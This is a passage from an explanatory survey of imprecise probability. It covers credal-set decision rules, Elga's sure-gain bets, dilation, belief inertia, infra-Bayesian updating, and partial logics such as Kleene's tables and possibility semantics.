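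E-admissibility allows an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Option 2 is best if the chance of heads is below 40%, option 3 if it is between 40% and two-thirds, and option 1 if it is above two-thirds. Option 5 is never best, so E-admissibility excludes it even though no single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution.

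E-admissibility depends on whether the set is convex. If the set contained only the two extreme distributions, with heads at 28% and 70%, option 3 would not be best under either, so E-admissibility would now exclude it. The worst-case rule and maximality would give the same results as before.

Maximality leaves the agent with four options and E-admissibility leaves three. Both allow fewer options as the set of distributions shrinks. If the agent learns that the chance of heads is between 50% and 60%, all three rules select option 3. The worst-case rule usually selects a single option even if the agent knows nothing about the coin, because it judges each option only by its least favourable distribution. It selects option 5 over option 3 because option 5's worst case is 0.07 better, although option 3 could be better by as much as 0.35.

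An agent that follows a more permissive rule needs another way to choose among the remaining options. Levi required an option to be E-admissible and then to meet further conditions that depend on the agent's values. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* defends maximality for choices about the distant future. It suggests that when maximality doesn't settle which act has the best consequences overall, the agent can turn to other moral reasons, such as a duty to address present atrocities.

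An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between options 1 and 2, adding 0.1 to both payoffs of option 1 should make it choose option 1. Under maximality and E-admissibility, the agent may still choose either option after this change, so these rules allow the kind of incomparability that Savage considered and set aside.

### Refusing a sure gain

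Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule of this kind gives an acceptable account of rational choice. In his example, an agent will be offered two bets, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent cares only about money, knows both bets are coming, and will not change its opinion about rain between the two offers. If it accepts both bets, it gains $5 whatever the weather.

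An agent with a single probability for rain always accepts at least one of the bets, because Bet A has a positive expected value if that probability is below 60% and Bet B has one if it is above 40%. Suppose instead that an agent's probabilities for rain range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If the agent considers each bet by itself, maximality and E-admissibility allow it to refuse both, which means giving up the $5 it would be certain to gain by accepting both.

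Elga considers several ways to rule this out. One is for the agent to bet as if the probability of rain were 45%, the midpoint of its range. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. Elga argues that if the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, it is equally strange for it to support an exact price. Another proposal is that refusing Bet A narrows the agent's range to between 60% and 80%, which makes Bet B attractive. This would require the agent to change its opinion about the weather without any new evidence about it.

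The agent could also choose a whole plan in advance. Under every member of the set, accepting both bets is worth $5 and refusing both is worth nothing, so all three rules forbid the plan of refusing both. The gain comes from choosing a policy, without changing the credal set. Elga objects that a plan cannot give the agent a new reason at the second choice. Suppose Sally has refused Bet A. Accepting Bet B now has the same consequences for her as it would if nobody had offered her Bet A, and she cares only about those consequences. Elga argues that if she may refuse Bet B in one case, she may refuse it in the other. Defenders of "resolute choice" reply that people who keep to their plans get more of what they want.

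An agent can avoid the problem without being bound by a plan. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, and independently Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, pointed out that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that the worst-case rule forbids this if the agent looks ahead. The agent can expect that if it accepts Bet A, it will also accept Bet B, because doing so replaces a possible loss with a certain $5. If it refuses Bet A, it can expect to refuse Bet B too and end with nothing. It therefore accepts Bet A and then Bet B.

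Other philosophers think a rational agent may refuse both bets. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. They also point out that a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable in value, which seems too strong. Sarah Moss explains people's conflicting intuitions about Elga's case by comparing it to a moral dilemma. Moss has also used imprecise probabilities to model rational changes of heart. Seamus Bradley later argued that Moss's approach has difficulty with a version of Ellsberg's choices.

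Elga's argument bears on decision rules more than on credal sets. An agent with the same range of 10% to 80% may refuse the sure gain if it follows maximality and considers the bets one at a time, but not if it follows the worst-case rule with foresight. The argument would count against the sets only if every usable rule failed. In his correction, Elga withdraws that claim for the worst-case rule, but adds that the rule has a different problem, because it sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

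### Evidence that widens the range

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately, dropping any member that gave the evidence a probability of zero. Updating this way can widen the range of probabilities that the set assigns to an event, an effect called dilation.

The philosopher Roger White gave a well-known example. Let X be a claim about which the agent knows almost nothing, so that the distributions in its set give X probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. A friend who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and paints over both sides. He writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He then tosses the coin in front of the agent. Before the toss, every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of 1/2.

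Suppose the coin lands with "X" facing up. It has landed heads exactly if X is true, so each member's probability for heads is now the same as its probability for X. A member that gave X a probability of 90%, for example, now gives heads 90%. The agent's range for heads has widened from exactly 50% to between 1% and 99%. It would have widened in the same way if the coin had landed with "not X" facing up.

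White thought this revealed a fault in imprecise probability. The agent knows beforehand that its range for heads will be 1% to 99% however the coin lands, so it seems it should already have that range. One answer is that the two possible later states of belief differ despite having the same range, because heads goes with X in one and with "not X" in the other. Each member's present probability of 1/2 for heads is also the average of the two probabilities it might have after the toss. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a similar loss of opinion occurs in a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not just a by-product of using sets of distributions.

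Dilation becomes a problem when the agent has to act. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, adds a bet that wins $100 if the coin lands heads and loses $90 if it lands tails. Before the toss, the bet's expected value is $5 under every distribution in the set. After the agent sees the coin, the expected value ranges from about −$88 to $98, so an agent that follows the worst-case rule refuses the bet. If it foresees that it will refuse, it will pay up to $5 to place the bet without looking.

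The statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent with a single probability distribution never has reason to pay to avoid free evidence. This holds for each distribution in the set. An agent that gives X a probability of 0.9 would take the bet after seeing "X" and refuse it after seeing "not X", for an average gain of $40.50. An agent that gives X a probability of 0.2 would do the opposite and gain $31 on average. Under either distribution, looking is better than settling for $5. But because the two distributions make the bet favorable after opposite results, the worst-case rule refuses it after either result. This reverses the agent's earlier plan to accept the bet, which is the kind of reversal that infra-Bayesian updating is designed to prevent.

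Molinari shows that under maximality the agent may pay a small amount to avoid looking at the evidence but doesn't have to. Bradley and Steele proved that accepting free evidence is always permissible under one version of maximality that covers sequences of choices. Molinari also defines a sense in which imprecise agents still treat their better-informed selves as experts. Dilation results from updating every member of the set, whatever rule the agent uses to choose, but whether the agent must pay to avoid evidence depends on that rule.

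### Sets that never learn

A credal set can also be so wide that evidence has no effect on its range. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the agent's set includes every possible prior for the first hypothesis, from 0 to 1. The agent then sees ten heads in a row. This result is about 3.5 billion times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so a member that assigned the first hypothesis a probability of 1/2 now assigns it almost 1. But a member that started with odds of 3.5 billion to one against the first hypothesis now assigns it about 1/2. After every member is updated, the set still includes every probability from 0 to 1 for the first hypothesis, so the agent's range for heads on the next toss is still 10% to 90%.

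This is called belief inertia, and the model of the copied bits has it by design. Even if a thousand odd bits in a row are 1s, the model's probability that the next odd bit is 1 still ranges from 0 to 1, because the model includes distributions on which the run ends there. That is reasonable for a hypothesis about only the even bits, but an agent with no other hypothesis could never learn a pattern in the odd ones.

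Walley thought that complete ignorance should be this unhelpful, and he recommended using slightly narrower sets. If the priors for the first hypothesis about the coin range from 1% to 99%, after ten heads even the distribution that started at 1% gives odds of about 35 million to one in favour of that hypothesis.

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia doesn't affect a large class of credal sets. Suppose each member begins with its own probability γ (gamma) for heads. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads on the next toss a probability of

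P(heads) = n/(n + λ) × h/n + λ/(n + λ) × γ

The larger λ (lambda) is, the more slowly the member's probability for heads changes as tosses are observed. If λ is 2 and γ is 1/2, the formula is Laplace's rule of succession. If λ is 2 for every member and γ takes every value between 0 and 1, then so do the initial probabilities for heads. After six heads in eight tosses, they run from 0.6 to 0.8, and after 98 tosses the range is only 0.02 wide. An agent represented by this set therefore starts with no definite view about the first toss but still learns from the results.

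It learns because λ is the same for every member. If the set also included members with ever larger values of λ, some of them would barely have moved after any given number of tosses, and the range would never narrow. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that this is a serious problem for a common reason for using sets, the philosopher James Joyce's view that an agent's set should contain every distribution compatible with its evidence. An agent with little evidence can rule out very few of the distributions that respond slowly to evidence, so nearly all of its beliefs would be inert. To avoid this, the agent must exclude some priors that its evidence allows. Vallinder concludes that the choice of a starting set is then largely subjective, which removes much of the set's advantage over a single subjective prior.

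Inertia arises before the agent makes any decision, so it is a problem with the representation. It affects sets that are too wide. A narrower set can avoid it, but justifying that set's limits remains difficult.

### Are the limits arbitrary?

Elga describes a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to defend any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and advocates of imprecise probability often use the case to support ranges. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, replies that ranges have the same problem, because it is also hard to explain why the evidence would support a range from 0.2 to 0.8 rather than one from 0.2 to 0.80001.

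Carr considers three answers. The first is that an agent may rationally adopt either range, but someone who prefers single probabilities can say the same about either of two numbers. The second is that the range should be 0 to 1 unless the agent knows the objective chances. People rarely know these, so they would have to be maximally uncertain about almost everything.

The third answer is that the range has no sharp edges. One could represent this by weighting the distributions, with less weight towards the extremes. The agent could then act on the weighted average. For example, if distributions that give toothpaste 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the average is 0.5. Carr argues that these weights are just the agent's probabilities for different claims about what its evidence supports. The agent then has a single distribution, along with some uncertainty about whether it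 is the rational one. Carr doesn't claim that this is the only reply available to defenders of sets.

*Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that the limits of a range are partly arbitrary, but argues that choosing them is less arbitrary than choosing a single number. It holds that the standards for judging evidence are vague, so no formal model can represent them perfectly. A set can still represent that the evidence doesn't settle which of two outcomes is more likely.

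Carr objects to the representation, and the objection is strongest in cases like the stranger's bag, where the evidence doesn't determine the ends of the range. In Ellsberg's urn, the number of marbles sets the limits of 0 and 2/3 for blue, and in the model of the copied bits, the rule sets the limits. An agent could still assign weights to the possible contents of the urn and average the resulting probabilities of blue, but it would then have a single probability for blue. If it maximised expected utility with that probability, it could not prefer both I to II and IV to III. Whether that counts against averaging depends on whether those preferences are rational.

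## How does an infra-Bayesian agent update and choose?

Like a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent assigns weights to its hypotheses, but each hypothesis can be a set of distributions, and the agent assigns no weights within the set. Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, introduced the framework in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The framework grew out of Kosoy's work on incomplete models, which covered forecasting but not agents whose actions affect what they observe.

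Appel and Kosoy wanted guarantees of good performance that don't depend on realizability. A world too complex for the agent to describe exactly may still have simple properties that the agent can learn and use, such as the copying rule for the even bits. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Kosoy called Bayesian agents dogmatic because they can only work with hypotheses of limited computational complexity and are therefore certain that the world's complexity is limited too. A set of distributions can be easy to describe even if no computer could calculate the probabilities that some of its members assign.

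### Distributions with a scale and a constant

An infradistribution is the belief state of an infra-Bayesian agent. Each member consists of a probability distribution, a scale s and a constant c, neither of them negative. If f is a bet whose payoff is always between 0 and 1, the member values it at

s × E(f) + c

where E(f) is the bet's expected payoff under the distribution. The bet's lower expectation is the smallest value that any member gives it, and the agent chooses by the worst-case rule. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every constant is 0.

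The scales and constants become useful once the agent has observed something. The scale records how probable those observations were under the distribution, and the constant records the payoff the agent would have expected from the observations that didn't occur. An infradistribution must also be closed and convex, and it must assign a value of 0 to a sure payoff of 0 and a value of 1 to a sure payoff of 1.

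Kosoy told Filan that it is more elegant to ignore an infradistribution's members and look only at the values they produce. An equal mixture of two bets is worth the average of their values under a single distribution, but may be worth more under an infradistribution. In Ellsberg's urn, 60 of the 90 marbles are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, so a $1 bet on either colour alone has a lower expectation of 0. An equal mixture of the two bets pays 50 cents if the marble is blue or yellow, and has a lower expectation of 33 cents. Kosoy compares this to risk aversion, since the agent gains by hedging.

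### Combining hypotheses with and without weights

An agent can combine hypotheses by averaging them or by uniting them (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). To average them, it takes one member from each hypothesis, mixes these members according to the prior weights, and repeats this for every possible selection. A bet's lower expectation is then the weighted average of its lower expectations under each hypothesis. To unite them, the agent pools all the members without weights, and the bet's lower expectation is the lowest it has under any hypothesis.

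Suppose an agent is choosing between two slot machines. Under its ordinary hypothesis, machine A pays $1 with probability 60% and machine B pays $1 with probability 40%. Under another hypothesis, a meteor strikes and the agent gets nothing whatever it does. If the agent gives these hypotheses weights of 95% and 5%, machine A is worth 57 cents and machine B 38 cents. If it instead takes the union of the hypotheses, both machines are worth nothing in the worst case, so it has no reason to prefer A.

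An infra-Bayesian agent considers the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages across hypotheses. Kosoy uses this to answer the common complaint that the worst case is always terrible. Anyone might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, for example, but sensible people don't choose their policies by how well they would do in that case. A disaster that makes every policy equally bad doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. If a meteor strike has a weight of 5% and some precaution would save 10 cents in the strike, the precaution adds half a cent to the average, so the agent takes it only if it costs about half a cent or less in ordinary conditions. This answer works only if the agent has given the disaster a small weight. If a single hypothesis leaves open whether the meteor will strike, the agent plans for the meteor.

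### Updating without abandoning a plan

Bets III and IV on Ellsberg's urn both pay $1 if the marble is yellow. Bet III also pays if it is red, and Bet IV if it is blue. The agent prefers Bet IV because its lower expectation is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for Bet III. Suppose the agent then learns that the marble is not yellow and may switch bets.

Updating each member separately reverses the agent's choice. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* calls this method "full Bayesian updating" and derives it from axioms about preferences. If b is the original probability of blue, the new probability of red is 1/3 divided by 1/3 + b. This ranges from 1/3, if the urn has no yellow marbles, to 1, if it has no blue ones. The new probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation is now 1/3 for Bet III and 0 for Bet IV, so the agent switches to Bet III. Both bets win if the marble is yellow,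 so planning to switch to Bet III if the marble isn't yellow is equivalent to holding Bet III from the start, which the agent considered worth half as much as Bet IV.

The infra-Bayesian update has three steps. The agent first removes the probability of yellow, the ruled-out outcome, from each distribution and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, so they no longer add up to 1. It then adds to each constant what yellow would have contributed, which is $1 times its probability. The table shows the result for three members of the set.

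| Blue marbles in the urn | Probability left on red | Probability left on blue | Constant | Value of Bet III | Value of Bet IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The lower expectations are still 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent keeps Bet IV. Finally, the agent renormalises so that a sure payoff of 0 is again worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. Both are already true here, so renormalising changes nothing.

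In general, let L be the evidence and let g be what the agent would have received if L had been false. Write V[f, g] for the original lower expectation of a plan that pays f if L is true and g if it is false. The updated value of f is

V(f | L) = (V[f, g] − V[0, g]) / (V[1, g] − V[0, g])

The formula only shifts and rescales the values of whole plans, so it never reverses their order.

With a single distribution, V[f, g] is the sum of a part from L and a part from outside it. The outside part is the same in every term, so it cancels and leaves Bayes' rule. For example, if the urn is known to contain 30 marbles of each colour, Bets III and IV are each worth 2/3 before renormalising. Subtracting 1/3 and dividing by 2/3 gives 1/2, the ordinary probability of either colour once yellow is ruled out. With a set of distributions, the outside part doesn't cancel, because the least favourable distribution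 may differ between options.

The rule also removes the incentive to avoid evidence in Molinari's example of the painted coin. A plan to keep the bet on heads whichever side faces up is worth $5 under every distribution. A plan to drop the bet after seeing "X" but keep it after seeing "not X" could lose about $44 on average. An infra-Bayesian agent that sees "X" compares the values of these plans and keeps the bet, so it has no reason to pay to avoid looking.

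Economists had already studied the problem. Kosoy has said that an equivalent rule, expressed through preferences, appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). That paper also defines maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability. In the urn example, this leaves the distribution with 60 blue marbles, and Bets III and IV are again worth 1/3 and 2/3. Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* builds on their earlier rules, which preserve the agent's plan and still leave it with an ordinary credal set. That set can depend on the agent's earlier choice or on the options it had.

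Another approach uses only sets for which updating each member separately does not lead the agent to abandon its earlier plans. *Ambiguity Aversion under Maximum Likelihood Updating* cites several studies of when this is possible, including one by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. It works if, for any two members, the set also contains the distribution that combines the first member's probability for the evidence with the second member's probabilities after updating on it. Enlarging the urn's set to meet this condition would let the probability of red fall as low as 1/9, although the agent knows that a third of the marbles are red.

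### Crisp and fuzzy sets

Credal sets are crisp, meaning that each distribution is either in the set or outside it. In a fuzzy set, distributions can belong to different degrees. A distribution's degree of membership, p, is the largest fraction by which one can multiply all its probabilities and still have a member of the set. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Appel and Kosoy now recommend in place of their own posts, begins with crisp sets and introduces fuzzy ones later, in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*.

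Gelb's posts use losses instead of payoffs. In terms of payoffs between 0 and 1, the value of a bet f under a distribution with degree p is p × E(f) + (1 − p). If p is close to 0, this value is close to 1 for any bet, so the distribution is rarely the worst case.

The update turned the urn's crisp set into a fuzzy one. The distribution with 60 blue marbles belongs to the new set with degree 1, the one with 30 has degree 2/3, and the one with none has degree 1/3. Each distribution's degree equals the probability it gave to "not yellow".

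Kosoy interprets a crisp set as a claim that the true distribution is inside it. The agent's expected payoff will be at least the lower expectation if the claim is true, but the agent has no guarantee otherwise. With a fuzzy set, the guarantee varies with the true distribution. After the update, for example, the value of 2/3 for Bet IV guarantees a winning chance of 2/3 if the urn has 60 blue marbles, 1/2 if it has 30, and 0 if it has none.

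A fuzzy set can also contain a distribution whose probabilities add up to less than 1. Gelb treats the missing probability as the chance of a logical contradiction. This can be used to describe Newcomb-like problems, where acting against a perfect prediction would be a contradiction.

### Laws and what it means to learn them

In the urn example, the agent's choice has no effect on the marble. Appel and Kosoy give an example where the agent acts within an environment. The agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and assigns no probabilities to them.

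| Policy | Expected payoff in COPY | Expected payoff in REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

In infra-Bayesianism, a law plays the role of a hypothesis about an environment. It maps each policy to a set of distributions over histories, which are the sequences of actions and observations that could result. In this example, the law maps the policy "always say 'tails'" to the set containing the distribution that COPY produces, the one that REVERSE HEADS produces, and every mixture of the two. A law is crisp if it maps every policy to a credal set.

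A list of environments would contain redundant detail. Suppose the agent takes one of two actions, and the outcome is always 0 in one environment and always 1 in another. Adding a third environment, where the outcome matches the action, makes no difference, because under any single policy it behaves like one of the other two. Policies here are deterministic, so an agent that wants to act randomly has to use a device in its environment, such as a coin, which may be biased or readable by someone else.

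An agent's regret under a law is the best lower expectation that any policy has under that law minus the lower expectation of the policy the agent follows. An agent learns a class of laws if its regret under every law in the class falls to zero as it gives more weight to the distant future. If any agent can learn a countable class, then an agent whose prior gives every law in the class a positive weight will learn it by choosing the policy with the highest average lower expectation, weighted by that prior. Kosoy and others have also proved bounds on how quickly regret falls in some settings.

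If the true environment obeys one of the laws in such a class, the agent will eventually do at least as well as that law guarantees, even if it never learns which environment it is in. Assuming that the environment obeys one of these laws is weaker than assuming realizability, but it is still an assumption about the world. Kosoy expects that none of the agent's hypotheses will fully describe the true environment, but that the environment will obey at least one informative law among them.

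The guarantee may be of little use. If a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, an agent can treat each possible bias as a separate hypothesis and learn from past tosses. But if the agent's only law allows a different bias at every toss, it can't learn anything about later tosses from past ones. It still has zero regret, because no policy could have guaranteed a better result.

Having several laws also helps with the belief inertia of a single wide set. An agent can give some weight to the model of the copied bits and some to a law under which most odd bits are 1s. A good policy is then to bet on the odd bits occasionally and stop if the bets keep losing. This policy does well if the more informative law is true and loses little if it is false.

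### Why plan for the worst case?

Kosoy defends the worst-case rule by the guarantees it provides, since choosing by the best case would offer no similar guarantees. The bet on bit 13 has an upper expectation of $2, so a best-case agent would accept it and every later bet like it, losing $1 each time if all the odd bits were 0. Kosoy has also described an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee one might demand of a policy can be written as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

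This defence gives anyone who wants guarantees a reason to use the rule, but it doesn't show that every rational agent should want guarantees. Suppose another agent chooses the odd bits and seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. A cautious person might make a small bet on 1. Kosoy points out that if an agent with a crisp set is offered a single bet and cares only about expected money, it should bet either as much as it can or nothing. At even odds, it would bet as much as it can if its probability range for a 1 were 52% to 60%, and nothing if the range were 45% to 60%. Some fuzzy infradistributions recommend an intermediate bet. But if someone picks an infradistribution because it produces the right amount of caution, it is unclear what facts about the other agent it represents.

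Another objection is that an agent that understands most of physics but not one kind of particle might treat the particle as an adversary. If a badly secured computer processed data from an experiment on the particle, the agent might conclude that a hostile intelligence now controlled the computer, and blow up the laboratory. Kosoy answers that an infra-Bayesian agent starts with a prior over many laws, and under some of them the particle behaves in an ordinary way. The agent's behaviour then depends on how much weight it gives those laws.

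The agent's designer has to choose the weights and decide what each law leaves open. Kosoy suggests starting with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but requires too much computation, then replacing each hypothesis with a less detailed law that it satisfies and that the agent can use. The designer still has to choose the prior, and to choose among the many laws that each hypothesis satisfies. Carr's objection that the limits of a credal set are arbitrary therefore applies to some laws, though it is weaker against laws like the one about copied bits.

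### Updates that depend on the agent's goals

The infra-Bayesian update uses g, the payoff the agent would have received if the evidence had been false, so agents with different goals can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In the urn, a yellow marble would have paid $1 under Bets III and IV, and after learning "not yellow" the agent prefers to bet on blue. A yellow marble pays nothing under Bet I, which pays only on red, or Bet II, which pays only on blue. Under these bets, the constants stay at 0. Before renormalising, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on blue is worth 0, so the agent prefers red.

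Renormalising has a strange result in this second case. The agent divides by 1/3, the lower probability of "not yellow", so the bet on red is now worth a full dollar. The agent would turn down a sure 99 cents for it, even though the chance of red may be as low as 1/3. This follows from its original plan because, before the draw, 99 cents payable only if the marble was not yellow had a lower expectation of 33 cents, slightly less than that of the bet on red.

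The weights of hypotheses also depend on g. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 50% each to Ellsberg's urn and to an urn with exactly 30 marbles of each colour. After it learns "not yellow", the weight of Ellsberg's urn rises to 60% if a yellow marble would have paid $1, and falls to 33% if it would have paid nothing. A Bayesian's weights would not depend on the payoff. The infra-Bayesian update multiplies each weight by V[1, g] − V[0, g], which measures how much the agent still has at stake under that hypothesis. If nothing the agent can do matters any more under a hypothesis, that hypothesis gets a weight of zero. The weights are therefore not simply probabilities that each hypothesis is true, and agents with different goals would have to return to their priors and observations to pool what they know.

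One can also ask why an agent should stick to its earlier plan. Suppose that in REVERSE HEADS, saying "heads" when the coin lands heads earns 0.1 instead of 0. Once the agent sees heads, saying "heads" guarantees at least 0.1, while saying "tails" might earn nothing. An infra-Bayesian agent still says "tails", because the lower expectation is 0.5 for always saying "tails" and 0.3 for naming the side that came up.

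Kosoy replies that one could equally ask why Bayes' rule should relate a Bayesian's beliefs to its earlier ones. Learning guarantees are also defined from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to achieve them should remain consistent with the prior. But the comparison with Bayes' rule is imperfect, because the agent in REVERSE HEADS has to give up either its original plan or the choice that looks best after the evidence. For a Bayesian with a single distribution, the two always agree.

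As Kosoy explained to Filan, an agent with an ordinary credal set can keep to its plan without scales or constants by choosing its whole policy in advance and following it. It then makes the same choices as it would with the infra-Bayesian update, so the consistency comes from evaluating whole policies, not from any change in what the hypotheses leave open. With the constants, the agent can make each choice as it arises, provided it knows what it would have done if the evidence had been different. Kosoy has since questioned whether the framework's guarantees needed the update rule, and considers good learning algorithms more important in practice.

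## How do partial logics and situations describe a world without settling every question?

An infradistribution can leave the odd-numbered bits of a sequence open, but each distribution in it still covers complete sequences. A description in a partial logic instead makes some sentences true and others false, gives the rest no value, and contains no probabilities. The logic must then specify what value, if any, a longer sentence has when one of its parts has none.

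### Kleene's tables

The logician Stephen Kleene introduced the best-known rules in 1938 to reason about computations that may never produce an output. Suppose one program works out whether p is true, another does the same for q, and either might run forever. Fitting, in *Kleene's Three Valued Logics and Their Children*, explains Kleene's "strong" tables by imagining that a computer runs both programs at once. If either program returns "false", then "p and q" is false and the computer can stop the other program. If one returns "true", the computer must wait for the other. The rule for "or" is the same with true and false swapped, and "not p" has a value only when p does.

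| p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | gap | gap | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| gap | gap | gap | gap |
| gap | false | false | gap |
| false | false | false | false |

If we write true as 1, false as 0 and a gap as 1/2, "and" takes the smaller of the two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. The 1/2 is only a label, not a probability. If p had probability 1/2, "p and not p" would still have probability 0, but these rules give it 1/2.

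We can order partial descriptions by how much they settle. One description extends another if it keeps all the other's values, and it may add others. "Bit 13 is 1 and bit 14 is 1" extends "bit 13 is 1", while neither "bit 13 is 1" nor "bit 13 is 0" extends the other. This ordering by information puts a gap below both true and false, whereas an ordering by truth puts it between them.

Kleene's tables are persistent, meaning that filling a gap never turns a true sentence false or a false one true. If p is true and q is a gap, "p or q" is already true, and it stays true whatever q turns out to be. Barwise, in *Some Computational Aspects of Situation Semantics* (1981), puts the same requirement on computations. An answer computed from partial information must stay the same under any extension of that information. This rules out drawing conclusions from gaps in the information. An agent that concludes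 a shop is open because its description doesn't list the shop as closed may have to withdraw the conclusion when it learns more.

Other tables are persistent too. Fitting notes that most implementations of the programming language Pascal evaluate both parts before computing "p and q", so a gap in either part makes the whole sentence a gap. Lisp evaluates the parts from left to right, so "false and gap" is false but "gap and false" is a gap. Kleene's strong tables settle as many sentences as any persistent three-valued tables can.

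### Is "p or not p" true when p is open?

In Kleene's logic, "p or not p" is neither true nor false whenever p is neither. No sentence built from "and", "or" and "not" is true in every description, because any such sentence is neither true nor false when all its basic sentences are. But many classical inferences remain valid. For example, q follows from p together with "not p or q", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* points out.

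Persistence explains why "p or not p" has to stay undecided when p is undecided. If p and q are both undecided, later information could make "p or q" true or false, so the truth table must leave it undecided. Because the table depends only on the values of the two parts, it must also leave "p or not p" undecided, even though p and "not p" can never both be false.

The same limitation affects the sequence whose even bits copy the odd ones. "Bit 14 equals bit 13" means that both are 1 or both are 0. If neither bit has a value, Kleene's tables give this sentence no value, so a Kleene description can't make the copying rule true for a pair of bits without assigning values to both. An agent can still use the rule as a premise and infer that bit 14 is 1 once it learns that bit 13 is.

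Supervaluation avoids this by considering every way of filling the gaps. It starts with a set of complete assignments of true and false and counts a sentence as "super-true" if it is true under all of them. "Saya is rich or Saya is not rich" is super-true because it holds on every precise meaning of "rich", even if Saya is a borderline case. For the copied bits, we can take every infinite sequence that begins with the observed twelve bits and obeys the rule. "Bit 14 equals bit 13" is then super-true, while "bit 13 is 1" is neither super-true nor super-false. Super-truth is persistent as well, since new information only removes assignments from the set. Every inference that is valid in classical logic is also valid here.

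Supervaluation has two drawbacks. First, the value of a sentence no longer depends only on the values of its parts, so an agent can't always work it out one step at a time. Thirty open sentences have over a billion complete assignments, and although a clever method can often avoid checking them all, no known method is fast in every case. Second, supervaluation is defined using complete worlds. A set of complete assignments is an event in the Bayesian sense, so supervaluation describes the copied bits in the same way as a coarse Bayesian description, but without the probabilities.

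### Classical logic without complete worlds

Possibility semantics makes "p or not p" true without using complete worlds. Lloyd Humberstone proposed it in 1981 for the logic of necessity and possibility. *Possibility Frames and Forcing for Modal Logic* (2025) finds essentially the same idea in earlier work by Kit Fine and in a 1981 paper by Johan van Benthem.

In the earlier example of finite strings of bits, if p is "bit 13 is 1", a twelve-bit string leaves both p and "not p" open, since "not p" is true at a string only if no extension of the string makes p true. "P or not p" is still true at the twelve-bit string, because every extension can be continued until it includes bit 13.

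Supervaluation would check complete infinite sequences, whereas possibility semantics checks only longer finite strings. As in Bolker's algebra, there are no complete worlds, because every finite string can be extended. Holliday distinguishes two ways such a description can be partial. It may fail to settle a sentence at all, or it may settle that one of two things is true without settling which. Kleene's descriptions are partial only in the first way, since his tables make an "or" sentence true only if one of its sides is true.

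Humberstone's models must meet two conditions, which *Algebraic Semantics for Relative Truth, Awareness, and Possibility* (2019) calls persistence and refinability. Refinability requires that if a basic sentence is open, a more detailed description makes it true and another makes it false, so added detail can always settle it either way. Kleene's gaps can also be permanent, as when a program never halts. Saul Kripke used Kleene's tables in his theory of truth for sentences that never receive a truth value. Possibility semantics is less suited to questions that have no answer than to an agent that has left out details.

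### Situations as parts of the world

The logician Jon Barwise and the philosopher John Perry wanted to base a theory of meaning on limited parts of the world, which they called situations. A situation might be a kitchen at noon or a conversation. It supports some facts and leaves others unsettled, and it is usually part of a larger situation that supports more. Barwise represents a type of situation as a partial function, which assigns 1 or 0 to some combinations of relations and objects and nothing to the rest. In his example, the function assigns 1 to "Jackie is a dog" and "Jackie belongs to Jonny", 0 to "Jackie is smart", and no value to "Jonny is tall".

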